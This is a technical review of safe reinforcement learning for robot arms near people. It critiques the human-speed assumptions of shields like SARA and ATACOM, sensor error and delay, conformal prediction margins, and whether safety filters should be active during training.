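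The step from energy to force is doubtful too. The energy limit is claimed to keep the force below 50 N, but with $F = \sqrt{2KT}$, 0.30 J stays under 50 N only if $K$ is below about 4,200 N/m. For a clamped hand with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, 0.30 J would correspond to 212 N. The shield reliably enforces a speed limit, but that doesn't show the limit is low enough, and the same limit applies whether the hand is free or flat on a table.

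Twelve people took part in 360 handovers with five objects, and the normal force stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95% of them. These low forces are encouraging for cooperative handovers, but the participants were told to act cautiously, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot. In a separate set of reaching trials, the robot missed its target by more than 1 cm half the time. The handover results don't show what happens when someone moves at the wrong moment.

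A designer could keep ContactRL's policy and put SARA shield beneath it. The policy would keep contact gentle, and the shield would enforce a verified limit based on the arm's real inertia, the body part contacted and whether anything was behind that body part.

### When the person supplies the energy

SARA shield's guarantee doesn't cover a person who actively moves into hurtful contact. Thumm and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, so they treat the collision speed as never higher than the robot's own speed. They note that most methods of this kind make the same assumption.

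The assumption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the check. SARA shield allows for a hand moving at 1.6 m/s in any direction, including straight at the robot, when it checks whether contact is possible, but ignores that speed when it checks whether the contact is harmless. An ordinary movement, such as a quick reach for a dropped screw, is enough to break the assumption.

Suppose the arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg moves at 0.42 m/s, its approximate limit for an edge-shaped tool and a free hand. If it hits a stationary 0.6 kg hand, about 0.05 J goes into deformation. If the hand is moving toward the arm at 1.6 m/s, they collide at 2.02 m/s and the deformation energy is 1.07 J, 23 times as much.

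Even if the arm were stationary, the same hand hitting it would produce 0.67 J, more than the blunt limit of 0.49 J. As with the braking shield, no limit on the robot's speed can prevent this. However, the arm's motion makes the collision about 60% more energetic, and the robot is responsible for the added energy.

A designer could allow for ordinary hand movements by subtracting their typical speed from the robot's limit. If hands usually approach at up to 0.2 m/s during a task, the arm would have to slow from 0.42 to 0.22 m/s in open space. Near the table, where its limit is 0.10 m/s, it would have to stop.

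## What must be assumed about the person

Subtracting a typical hand speed from the robot's limit only works if the designer knows how fast hands move. All four approaches depend on assumptions like this one. Their guarantees have the form "if the person moves like this, and the sensors measure it this well, the robot won't do that", and they differ a lot in what comes after the "if":

| | Person's speed | Person's response to the robot | Error in measured pose | Measurement delay | Robot's tracking of its planned motion |
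|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties and cost limits | As in the simulator | As in the simulator | As in the simulator | As in the simulator | As in the simulator |
| ATACOM | Known or estimated at each moment | None (the simulated person ignores the robot) | None | None | Accurate |
| Braking shield (2022) | At most 2 m/s | Any | Within a known bound | Not specified | Exact |
| SARA shield (2024) | At most 1.6 m/s | Any, except moving into a harmful contact | Within a known bound | Within a known bound | Within a known bound |

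With penalties, the designer never has to specify a top speed for a hand, but the policy is trained only on simulated people and relies on real people resembling them in every respect. It's hard to know in advance which differences matter. For ATACOM, Liu and colleagues state that safety requires "perfect perception" and a high-performance tracking controller. The two shields replace most of these assumptions with numerical bounds, which an engineer can at least check.

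### How fast a hand can move

The shields assume different top speeds for a person, although both papers cite the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which specifies how far from a hazard to place light curtains, pressure-sensitive mats and similar safeguards. Thumm and Althoff use 2 m/s, while Thumm and colleagues use 1.6 m/s. During the 0.225-second stop calculated earlier, a hand would cover 0.45 m at the first speed and 0.36 m at the second.

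Both figures are also in the current edition, which came out in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, an explainer by a maker of safety equipment, gives its formula for the separation distance:

$$S = K\,T + D_{DS} + Z .$$

$K$ is the speed at which the person approaches, and $T$ is the response time of the whole system. $D_{DS}$ is how far a body part can get past the safeguard before triggering it, and $Z$ covers supplemental distances. $K$ is 2 m/s for upper limbs and 1.6 m/s for walking. If the calculation with 2 m/s gives a distance of more than 0.5 m, the designer may use 1.6 m/s instead, but the result must then be at least 0.5 m.

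Leaving out the last two terms, a response time of 0.4 seconds gives 0.80 m at 2 m/s, so the designer may use 1.6 m/s instead, which gives 0.64 m. A response time of 0.225 seconds gives only 0.45 m, so the designer must use 2 m/s. The lower speed is therefore allowed only for longer distances, presumably because someone who starts farther away has to walk as well as reach. This doesn't support the assumption in SARA shield that no body part ever approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, least of all for a hand that starts 30 cm from the robot.

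The higher figure isn't a physical maximum either. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition, describes its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". It does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it notes that other types of approach can be faster. It also applies only to protecting people aged 14 and over. These limits are reasonable for deciding where to mount a light curtain in a factory, but they are less reassuring as the premise of a mathematical proof, since a worker who trips beside the robot may throw out a hand faster than the proof allows.

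Even an ordinary reach can come close to these speeds. Researchers often describe reaching with the minimum-jerk model, in which the hand speeds up and slows down as smoothly as possible. Its peak speed is then 1.875 times its average speed. The table applies this model to a 60 cm reach and gives the greatest distance the hand covers in any 0.225-second interval.

| Duration of the reach | Average speed | Peak speed | Greatest distance in 0.225 s |
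|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 0.75 m/s | 1.4 m/s | 30 cm |
| 0.6 s | 1.0 m/s | 1.9 m/s | 38 cm |
| 0.4 s | 1.5 m/s | 2.8 m/s | 51 cm |

During the stop, a brisk but ordinary reach lasting 0.6 seconds carries the hand beyond the 36 cm allowed by a 1.6 m/s limit, but not beyond the 45 cm allowed by a 2 m/s limit. A reach lasting 0.4 seconds, such as a grab at something rolling off the table, exceeds both distances. A punch can be faster still. At a steady 4 m/s, a hand would cover 90 cm during the stop, twice what the braking shield allows for.

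A hand that moves faster than the assumed speed doesn't necessarily cause an accident. It has to be heading for the arm, and the arm will usually have started to brake. In the worst case from the stopping example, an arm turning at 2 rad/s begins to brake when the hand is 63 cm away. If the hand approaches at 2.5 m/s instead of the assumed 2 m/s, it touches the arm after about 0.18 seconds, when the point of contact on the arm is still moving at roughly 0.25 m/s. At 4 m/s, double the assumed speed, contact comes after 0.12 seconds, with the arm still moving at about 0.7 m/s.

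On this evidence, I expect most designers to prefer 2 m/s to 1.6 m/s, because the higher figure adds only 9 cm in the example.

### Predicting the movement instead

The camera-based shield by Thumm, Frei and colleagues replaces the worst-case bound with predictions, whose error margins it sets from past errors using conformal prediction.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose a program predicts where a person's hand will be in 0.2 seconds, and an engineer tests it on 19 recorded reaches that played no part in training it. The five largest errors are 5.2, 5.9, 6.7, 8.1 and 12.4 cm. To cover a share $1-\alpha$ of future reaches, the engineer sorts the $n$ errors from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank

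$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% coverage, $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$. The 18th smallest error is 8.1 cm, so the robot has to stay clear of a ball with a radius of 8.1 cm around the predicted position, plus the size of the hand.

If the next reach comes from the same source as the 19 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it takes one of the first 18 is therefore 18/20, or 90%. This holds however good or bad the program is, because a bad program's large errors produce a large margin.

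High coverage needs a lot of data. In the example, a margin with 95% coverage has to equal the largest error, 12.4 cm, and no finite margin can guarantee 99%. The camera-based shield has a target of 99.99%, which takes at least 9,999 examples. A camera running at 30 frames a second collects that many in under six minutes, but neighbouring frames from the same reach are nearly identical, so six minutes of one person stacking blocks is much weaker evidence than 9,999 separate reaches by many people.

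The coverage is also an average over all reaches. If 5% of reaches are very fast and the margin fails on all of them, overall coverage is still 90% when the margin covers 94.7% of the others. Failures on fast reaches are worse because a fast hand leaves the robot the least time to stop.

The most serious problem arises when people change their behaviour in response to the robot. Suppose the engineer recorded the 19 reaches beside a stationary arm. Once the arm moves, people pull back or hurry in one reach out of ten, and the prediction is then always off by more than 8.1 cm. The share of reaches outside the margin becomes

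$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19 ,$$

nearly double the intended 10%. The new reaches no longer come from the same source as the recorded ones, so the ranking argument doesn't apply.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because each policy update can change how the robot moves and therefore how people react to it. The margin can also affect how people move, because a smaller one lets the robot work closer to them. Someone may move quite differently with a robot arm 10 cm from their wrist than with one 50 cm away. An engineer can record new reaches and recalculate the margin, but the robot may then behave differently again.

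A worst-case bound does not have this weakness, because a limit of 2 m/s covers a flinch at 1.5 m/s even if no one has flinched before. The worst-case bound therefore seems the better choice while a policy is still changing. Conformal margins make more sense once the policy is fixed and the recordings come from people working beside that robot.

### How people respond to the robot

In most of the recordings these methods use, the person had no moving robot to respond to. Liu and colleagues recorded about 18,000 data points of someone moving near a table without considering the robot, and started each training episode at a random point in the recording. If each data point is one frame at the controller's 30 Hz, that is about 10 minutes of movement. Thumm and Althoff used a single recording from a public collection, and shifted its position by up to 20 cm and its start time by up to a second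 so that the policy wouldn't memorise it.

If simulated people always stepped aside, a policy could learn to clear its path by driving towards them, which would be dangerous in a real workshop. Training with people who ignore the robot prevents this, because the policy has to do all the avoiding itself. However, this training doesn't prepare the policy for people who react to the robot, such as someone who dodges left just as the robot goes around them on that side.

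Thumm and colleagues offer a little evidence on how much awareness matters. SARA shield was about as efficient when the user could see a real arm moving as it was with the recordings made beside a stopped robot, and they conclude that performance doesn't differ significantly when the user is aware of the robot. This result is useful for estimating productivity but much less useful for judging safety, because someone who flinches once an hour would barely change the average efficiency.

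A robot could also learn how a particular person reacts. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya and Liu, 2022) studies a robot that explores to improve its model of the person while trying to stay safe. But to decide which exploratory movements are safe, the robot needs some model of the person, the same model it is trying to improve. A cautious designer could start with the worst-case bound and use the learned model only to choose among movements the bound already permits. The robot would then learn more slowly, since it could never find out what people do when it comes closer than the bound allows.

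A simpler option is to keep predictions out of the safety rule. *Human intention recognition by deep LSTM and transformer networks* describes a collaborative robot that tries to recognise what the worker intends to do. Its collision prevention depends only on the distance between the worker's hand and the tip of the robot's arm, so a wrong guess about the worker's intentions doesn't change the stopping rule. The robot moves at normal speed when the distance is over 30 cm, slows smoothly below that, and stops at 5 cm.

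The distances look too short, though. A hand moving at 2 m/s crosses the 25 cm slowing zone in 0.125 seconds and the last 5 cm in another 0.025 seconds. The rule also depends on a depth camera locating the hand to within a few centimetres.

### Errors and delays in the measured pose

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured how well a depth camera locates a person's body parts. They attached 25 markers to one person, who stood, sat and moved in front of an Intel RealSense camera. Neural networks located the person in the colour image, and the camera supplied the depth. Bricher and Müller then compared the results with marker-based motion capture, collecting about 1,000 samples per body part in each test.

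The networks that locate individual body parts had a depth error of about 15 cm when the person was within 4 m of the camera. Sideways errors were smaller, around 7 cm for most body parts. At 6 m, the depth error exceeded 50 cm for some parts, mainly the arms. The networks had particular trouble with the outstretched arms of people sitting far from the camera.

Bricher and Müller calculate their upper error estimates from average errors and standard deviations, so even these figures aren't the strict upper limits that a safety proof needs. If errors follow a normal distribution, about one reading in six is more than one standard deviation above the average. A shield that treats 15 cm as the largest possible error could therefore be wrong several times a second.

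Delay adds to the problem, because the hand keeps moving while the computer processes the image. *Speed and separation monitoring* combines the two effects in a formula for the minimum gap, which *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors that detect nearby objects, applies to a real arm:

$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r .$$

The person moves at $v_h$ during the robot's reaction time $T_r$ and its stopping time $T_s$. The robot moves at $v_r$ until it reacts, then travels a further $S_s$ while it brakes. $C$ is the distance a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the errors in the positions of the person and the robot.

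The survey's example is the UR10e, a collaborative arm with a top speed of 5 m/s. With a person moving at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 5 cm, the required gap is 0.236 m. This figure leaves out $C$ and $Z_d$, which depend on the sensor. The stopping distance also looks too short, since an arm that slows steadily from 5 m/s to rest in 100 milliseconds travels 25 cm. The table starts with the published figure, corrects the stopping distance, then adds the 66-millisecond delay of the camera-based shield and the depth errors that Bricher and Müller measured.

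| | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Published example | 0.24 m |
| With a stopping distance of 25 cm | 0.44 m |
| With a sensing delay of 66 ms as well | 0.87 m |
| With a depth error of 15 cm as well | 1.02 m |
| With a depth error of 50 cm instead | 1.37 m |

The delay alone doubles the corrected gap, mostly because a fast robot travels 33 cm before it can react. Some systems are even slower. Bricher and Müller measured delay by having the robot's controller flash a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow down after the flash. The resulting allowance for human movement reached almost 1.4 m, or nearly 0.9 seconds of movement at 1.6 m/s. They ran each test for five minutes, so they could easily have missed an occasional longer delay. Errors in the robot's own position were negligible by comparison, at about 1 cm.

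Sensing error and delay also limit the braking shield, but the delay adds only the distance the hand travels, because the arm's own position is known. If the sensors place a hand 40 cm from the arm in the stopping example, motion capture with an error of 4 mm and a delay of 10 milliseconds would let the arm move towards the hand at about 1.25 rad/s. With the depth camera, the error takes up 15 cm of that distance and the delay another 13 cm, leaving 12 cm, which allows only about 0.3 rad/s. A laboratory result obtained with motion capture can therefore make a robot seem about four times as fast near people as it would be with an ordinary depth camera.

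### People the sensors miss

An error bound applies only when the sensors find the person. Bricher and Müller report that one of their networks, which draws a box around each person it recognises, failed to detect people in certain poses. If the program treats "no person found" as an empty workspace, the robot speeds up.

Partly hidden bodies also caused problems. The pose network finds each joint in the image, then averages the depth over a small window around it, for example 10 by 10 pixels. At 4 m, that window covers about 8.5 by 6.5 cm, which is wider than most wrists, so some of its pixels can show whatever is behind the arm. If a fifth of the window's pixels show a wall 1 m farther away, the wrist appears 20 cm farther from the camera than it is. When the robot is between the person and the camera, this error makes the gap between person and robot look larger than it is.

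Body part segmentation labels every pixel that belongs to a body part and uses the nearest depth among them, which makes this overestimate less likely. It was also the most accurate and robust method in the tests. But all the methods discard very small depth readings, because mismatches between the camera's two images can produce false ones. This could also remove real readings from a hand right in front of the lens.

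More cameras would help, since an object that hides an arm from one camera may not hide it from another. Bricher and Müller recommend combining several cameras so their results can be cross-checked, and describe their own system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety device. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 covers protective devices based on stereo vision, so cameras aren't excluded in principle.

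A laser scanner avoids the recognition problem because it reacts to any object in its field, so nobody has to teach it what a crouching person looks like. The disadvantage is that it can't tell a worker from a trolley or a hand from a shoulder. It also has to allow for how far someone can reach past the monitored area. For light-beam devices, Bricher and Müller give this intrusion distance as

$$C = 8\,(d - 14)$$

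in millimetres, where $d$ is the size of the smallest object that the device reliably detects. A device that detects objects of 30 mm needs an extra 128 mm.

In a test where a robot tightened three screws on an engine block beside a worker, the best camera method shortened the cycle by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner. This gain is useful, but it was measured over ten repetitions with one person. Many factories would probably accept the longer cycle to use a sensor that doesn't need to recognise people.

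Proximity sensors on the robot's surface measure outwards from the arm, so the arm can't block their view of a hand beside it as it can block a camera's. The survey considers them very well suited to speed and separation monitoring, but their range limits how fast the robot can move. In the stopping example, an arm turning at 0.5 rad/s needs a gap of 16.5 cm, which is just within the range of a 20 cm sensor. At 2 rad/s, it needs 63 cm, which is well beyond that range.

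A sensor's coverage seems to matter more than its detail. In the simulated dodgeball experiments, Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared their wide-area sensors, which return only a distance, with sensors that return an 8-by-8 grid over a narrow 45-degree view. Robots trained on the raw grids almost never learned to dodge, with an average success rate of at most 2% over training. Keeping only the nearest reading from each grid greatly increased the success rate, but the wide-area sensors still did better, which the researchers attribute to their greater coverage.

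They also assume that the sensors have no noise or delay, on the grounds that an engineer would choose to eliminate both. On a real robot, an engineer can reduce noise and delay but has to add whatever remains to the gap. A single distance doesn't identify the body part, so a robot using SARA shield's energy limits would have to assume that the nearest object is a face.

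## Whether safety must hold during training

Collisions in simulation injure no one, so a designer could let the robot hit simulated people freely during training, then add a braking shield or a distance constraint before it works near real people. Thumm and Althoff, like Liu and colleagues, instead keep the protection active from the first random action. Both options protect people near the finished robot, so as long as training stays in simulation, the question is which one produces the better policy.

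### The case for unprotected training

A robot can learn from collisions during training. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note that unprotected agents may sometimes learn more about how their environment behaves, because they try actions that a safety check would forbid. Some learned safety systems depend on these unsafe actions. *FAITH* (2026) trains a safety filter alongside the policy and keeps records of earlier unsafe moments so that the filter doesn't forget them. The learned filter only approximates an ideal one, so the deployed controller has no formal guarantee.

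Protection also takes computing time. Thumm and Althoff's simulation ran about five times faster than real time with the shield on, so each 200-millisecond action took about 40 milliseconds to simulate. The shield's 50 checks took about 25 of those milliseconds. Unless the checks ran in parallel with the rest of the simulation, leaving them out would have made training more than twice as fast.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on it. If the filter always stops the arm in time, the only penalty for driving it straight at people is a delay. A policy trained this way would be dangerous if someone later switched the filter off.

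### Two experiments with the braking shield

Thumm and Althoff trained their simulated six-jointed arm with and without the shield, using the same settings and learning algorithm for both. The algorithm, soft actor-critic, rewards varied actions as well as task performance. Training lasted 6,000 episodes, each with up to 100 actions (20 seconds). An episode ended early if the arm reached its goal or collided.

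In the first experiment, the arm started from a fixed position and had to reach a random goal, which the person sometimes blocked. In the second, Thumm and Althoff chose the start and goal so that the shortest path ran into the person. This goal was always free, so the arm could go around the person or wait for them to leave the table.

| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals: dangerous collisions | About 20% of episodes | None |
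| Random goals: success at the end of training | About 65% | About 65% |
| Person in the way: dangerous collisions | Almost every episode in the first half of training, about 25% in the second | None |
| Person in the way: result | Did not learn to reach the goal | Learned to move around the person |

With random goals, the arm without the shield learned slightly faster, despite some 1,200 dangerous collisions, possibly because the shield kept stopping the other arm, which then explored less of the workspace early on. The shield didn't increase the final success rate either, so on this task it gave no benefit to someone who cared only about success in simulation. It seems to have turned dangerous collisions into timeouts and harmless contacts with a stationary arm.

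The second experiment is the best evidence for protection during training. Thumm and Althoff attribute the improvement to avoiding collisions that end the episode. Their algorithm probably magnified this effect. After each episode, it adds four examples for every recorded action, each treating a position the arm reached later in that episode as the goal. A collision ends the episode before the arm gets past the person, so these substitute goals all lie on the near side. A shielded arm stops instead, so the episode continues and the arm can still reach the far side if the person moves or the policy finds another way.

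But ending the episode at a collision was a design choice. A simulator could move the arm back a few centimetres and carry on, which might give an unprotected policy the same chance to find the way around. Thumm and Althoff tried to help the unprotected policy by letting it choose actions 50 or 250 times a second, without success. This isn't surprising if they kept the discount factor at 0.99, because a reward five seconds away would then keep 78% of its weight at 5 actions a second and practically none at 250.

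The experiments also didn't test training without the shield and then switching it on, which is the option a defender of unprotected training would choose. Each version had the same protection, or lack of it, throughout. With random goals, adding the shield afterwards might have worked quite well. In the second experiment, it would have prevented the collisions, but the arm couldn't have learned a way around the person from it.

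### ATACOM against plain learning

Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM, which limits actions by distance, with plain soft actor-critic and with the safety layer that Dalal and colleagues proposed. They used three simulated tasks: reaching across a table, reaching into a bookcase, and driving a wheeled robot through a room. In the driving task, a second robot crossed the room without reacting to the first. For each task, they tuned the learning rates on five runs, then trained 25 new runs for 2 million steps with the best settings. In the two reaching tasks, a collision ended the episode and incurred a 1,000-point penalty.

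In the reaching tasks, ATACOM learned faster and performed better than the other two methods, with almost no collisions and fewer joint-limit violations. In the driving task, plain soft actor-critic learned to reach the target but not to avoid the other robot, despite a high collision penalty. Liu and colleagues attribute this to collisions ending the episode, which is also Thumm and Althoff's explanation. The late corrections described earlier hurt the safety layer's performance in this task, while ATACOM got closer to the target with far fewer collisions.

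These results favour protection during training, but they have the same limitation as the shield experiments, because ATACOM was active both during and after training. In the driving task, a simple controller that headed straight for the target, with ATACOM correcting it, did better than the policy trained with ATACOM. This suggests that restricting actions mattered more than learning in that task. A moving obstacle eventually gets out of the way, so the simple controller didn't get stuck as it had at the bookcase.

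Of the four tasks, only cup-carrying includes a simulated person. In that task, ATACOM averaged 9.2 ± 8.11 collisions over 2 million training steps. At 30 steps a second, that is about one every two hours, which would be far too many with a real person at the table. The large spread suggests that some training runs had nearly twice the average number of collisions.

It is also unclear how many collisions ATACOM prevented, because Liu and colleagues didn't run the other methods on this task. They left those methods out to save computing time and energy, since the methods had already done worse on easier tasks. A robot with no safety method would probably have hit the person much more often.

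The finished policy brought the cup to within 14 cm of the target on average. Over 10,000 test steps, the robot spilled in an average of 4 episodes, or about one in five if each episode lasted 500 steps, as in the reaching tasks. ATACOM restricts the arm's movement near people, but the robot learns to keep the cup upright only through the reward.

### What the learner records

A filter complicates learning because the robot doesn't always take the action the policy outputs. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to change an unsafe action.

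Suppose an action is a number between −1 and 1, only values from −0.2 to 0.2 are currently safe, and the policy outputs 0.8.

- **Replacement** substitutes some other safe action. This could be a random one, such as −0.1, or a failsafe action such as braking.
- **Projection** chooses the nearest safe action, 0.2.
- **Masking** lets the policy choose only among safe actions. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range to fit, so 0.8 becomes $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. An output of 0.1, which was already safe, becomes 0.02.

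The method used to correct unsafe actions affects which actions the robot tries during training. Suppose an untrained policy picks actions evenly between −1 and 1, but only those between −0.2 and 0.2 are safe. Projection turns 80% of the actions into −0.2 or 0.2, so the robot spends most of its time at the limit of what is safe. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left very few safe actions at the next step. Random replacement and masking both spread the actions evenly over the safe range.

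The learning algorithm stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the filter has changed the action, there are four ways to fill in the record. For a step with a reward of −1, projection would give:

| Type of record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.8 | −1 |
| Adaption penalty | 0.8 | −1 minus a penalty |
| Safe action | 0.2 | −1 |
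| Both | 0.8 and 0.2, as two records | −1 minus a penalty for the first, −1 for the second |

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the part of the algorithm that estimates the value of actions should learn from the action the robot carried out, because otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that never happened. This is right if the goal is to learn about the robot alone. If the safety filter will always be there, learning from the policy's original output is also valid. For example, if the filter reduces any output above 0.2 to 0.2, an output of 0.8 really does make the robot move by 0.2. But every output from 0.2 to 1 then has the same result, so training doesn't push the policy back into the safe range unless outputs outside it are penalized.

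Krasowski and colleagues tested the options on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. On the quadrotor, the adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and its reward exceeded the average for the unprotected agents. Storing the safe action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. A random replacement can differ greatly from any action the policy would have chosen, which is a particular problem for algorithms designed to learn from data generated by the current policy.

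The protected agents performed better at the start of training and converged about as fast as the unprotected ones or faster. The unprotected agents were still breaking the safety limits after their performance levelled off. These results support protecting agents during training, though neither task includes anything like a person. The disturbances were random and bounded, while a person can stay in the robot's way for a whole episode.

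Thumm and Althoff's shield doesn't fit neatly into the table because it can slow the arm at any of the 50 checks within an action, so there may be no single alternative action to store. Their published training procedure stores the policy's original action and adds no penalty for braking.

### Making interventions rarer

A policy can learn to trigger the shield less often even without a penalty. In the human task from Thumm and colleagues' 2023 study of interventions, the policy triggered the shield up to 30 times per 400-action episode early in training and about 10 times later. Changing risky actions in advance reduced this to about one.

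To do this, the system checks the *whole* action before the arm starts moving, followed by a full stop. If the person could get in the way at any point, the system has two options:

- **Proactive replacement** draws random actions and uses the first one that passes the check. If none passes after a set number of attempts, the arm stays where it is.
- **Proactive projection** looks along the straight line from the arm's current position to where the action would take it, and goes only as far as it can without entering the person's reachable occupancy. If the arm is already too close, it moves to the nearest point outside.

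The shield still checks every small movement, so a mistake here wastes time but does not reduce safety. In the human task, Thumm and colleagues applied projection only to the end of the arm to save computing time, so its elbow could still trigger the brakes.

Which option worked better depended on the task. On the human task, over five training runs, replacement had no effect on performance and projection lowered it slightly. In a benchmark with a simple mobile robot, replacement often failed to find a safe action, while projection greatly reduced interventions in all four versions of the task.

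Thumm and colleagues count how often the arm braked, not how often the system changed an action beforehand, so the drop to one intervention per episode doesn't mean that the policy itself became ten times safer. Because the advance check covers the whole action at once, it also rejects some actions that the shield would have allowed. If an engineer removed the advance check after training, much of the braking could return.

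### Keeping the same filter after training

A policy that trains without a safety filter can learn habits that the filter later blocks. For instance, it might learn that the fastest route passes 20 cm from a worker's hand, because the simulated worker never moved that hand at the wrong moment. With the filter on, the arm in the earlier stopping example would have to slow to about 0.6 rad/s if it moved towards the hand at that distance, which may make this route the slowest. If the policy had trained with the filter on, the delay would have occurred during training, and the policy could have learned another route.

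According to *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), an unsafe policy can trigger so many corrections that the robot drifts far from its intended behaviour. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains policies for a competitive "touchdown" game, calls it critical to use the same safety filter in training and deployment, because the policy then learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. The policy in *FAITH* also adapts to its safety filter by training through it, without any safety term in its reward.

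The opposite worry is that a filter holds learning back. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it doesn't have to. They consider a perfect filter $\phi$, which turns a proposed action $a$ in state $s$ into the action $\phi(s,a)$ that the robot carries out. It has two properties:

$$\phi(s,a) \text{ is always safe}, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ whenever } a \text{ is already safe}.$$

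The first property means that everything the robot does behind the filter is safe, so no policy can earn more reward there than the best safe policy. The second means that the best safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so it earns as much with the filter as without. The highest reward achievable behind the filter is therefore that of the best safe policy. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary problems will also converge behind the filter, while the robot stays safe throughout. In a standard set of simulated tasks, Oh and colleagues saw no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

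The theorem shows that filters don't *necessarily* reduce performance, but its conditions are hard to meet near people. The braking shield isn't a perfect filter, because its capsules include empty space and it can only slow the arm along its path, even when moving sideways would be safe. It can therefore rule out the best safe policy. The theorem also requires the environment to follow the same rules throughout, but people's behavior changes as they get used to a robot over weeks of working beside it. Finally, the theorem covers the end result of learning, not how long learning takes.

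The evidence is mixed on whether safety filters speed up learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter helped a drifting car learn faster and earn more reward. The filter changed the policy's steering heavily at first, and less and less as training went on. Thumm and Althoff's arm, by contrast, learned slightly faster without protection when its goals were random. Filters seem to help most when failures would otherwise keep ending episodes before the robot has learned anything.

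The policy still needs its filter because, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* points out, the safety guarantee covers the filtered action. Since the filter has to stay, the policy's reliance on it is a smaller problem than it first appears, provided that the robot also stops when the filter fails.

It seems sensible to train with the same filter that the finished robot will use, though early training could perhaps omit it to save computing time. Testing this directly would require training policies with and without the filter, then comparing them near people with the filter on for both.

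### Learning beside real people

Safety during training matters more when the person is real, because a collision can hurt them. Krasowski and colleagues consider safety guarantees during learning essential for safety-critical training or fine-tuning in the physical world.

Training from scratch beside a person is impractical. Liu and colleagues say that ATACOM could do it in principle, but that the robot would have to run for too long, someone would have to reset the scene after each episode, and the random commands used for exploration may be bad for the motors. Thumm and Althoff trained for 6,000 episodes with a simulated person. On a real robot, those episodes could take up to 33 hours of movement, plus another 17 hours if each reset took 10 seconds, and a real person would have to walk up to the table with a wrench 6,000 times.

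With virtual reality headsets, real people could take part in training without danger. *Human-Robot Gym* mentions simulators that work this way but rejects them for training from scratch because it takes too long.

Researchers have trained real robots in other settings. Thumm and Althoff cite work by Gu and colleagues, who had several robots learn in parallel to open doors. Liu and colleagues cite Pham and colleagues, who trained a real robot to reach for targets while an optimisation layer corrected its actions. Thumm and Althoff doubt that this layer would be enough near people, because constraints are difficult to write for complex human movements that are unknown in advance. The layer also has to find an exact solution in the time available.

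Fine-tuning a policy already trained in simulation is more realistic. If an engineer fine-tuned the arm for 200 episodes of up to 20 seconds each, the episodes would total at most a little over an hour. If the arm still collided in 25% of them, as the unprotected arm did late in the second experiment, it would hit the person about 50 times while moving. The shield would prevent these collisions as long as its assumptions about the person and the sensors held. Penalties alone couldn't prevent them, and ATACOM's record in simulation suggests that it would need a backup.

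Fine-tuning may not always be necessary. In *Human-Robot Gym*, where the shield is always on, policies learned to lift an object together with a simulated person who replayed recorded movements. Each policy trained on seven of the nine recordings and did only slightly worse on the other two. This suggests that a policy can handle movements it hasn't seen, at least when they come from similar recordings of the same task. Recordings can't show how people respond to a particular robot, though, so some adjustment on site may still be useful.

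*Human-Robot Gym* tested six tasks, and two remained unsolved: taking an object from a person and stacking blocks with a person. It attributes the difficulty mainly to complex manipulation and human movement. The shield may also have contributed, but no one trained the same policies without it.

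## How the methods are tested with people

Liu and colleagues ran 25 trials in which their cup-carrying robot never hit the person at the table. They concluded that the robot fails a few tasks "to ensure 100% safety". Thumm and Althoff want a guarantee that also covers movements nobody has tried, which no number of trials can provide.

A test can establish more when the person in it is lifelike and researchers can run it many times. A simulator can replay a recorded reach thousands of times overnight, but the recorded motion doesn't respond to the robot. Testing with real people captures their responses, but they get tired and may get hurt if the robot fails.

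### Replaying recorded movements

The simplest way to simulate a person is to replay motion-capture recordings, so the figure doesn't react to the robot. Liu and colleagues did this in their 1,000-run test of the distance field ReDSDF. They argue that if the simulated person had dodged the robot, they couldn't have told whether the controller was avoiding collisions. They say the replayed figure approximates someone who isn't paying attention.

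Replaying recorded human motion works less well when the person has to respond to the robot. HandoverSim simulates people passing objects to robots. According to *Human-Robot Gym*, its recorded hand picks up an object, presents it, then stays still, so the benchmark tests whether a robot can take objects from a motionless hand. The thesis *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) studies the harder case where the person and the robot move at the same time. It notes that the existing handover benchmark has only 144 scenarios. *DexH2R* (2025) adds real-world handover data for a robotic hand with fingers, but a recorded person can't respond to a new policy.

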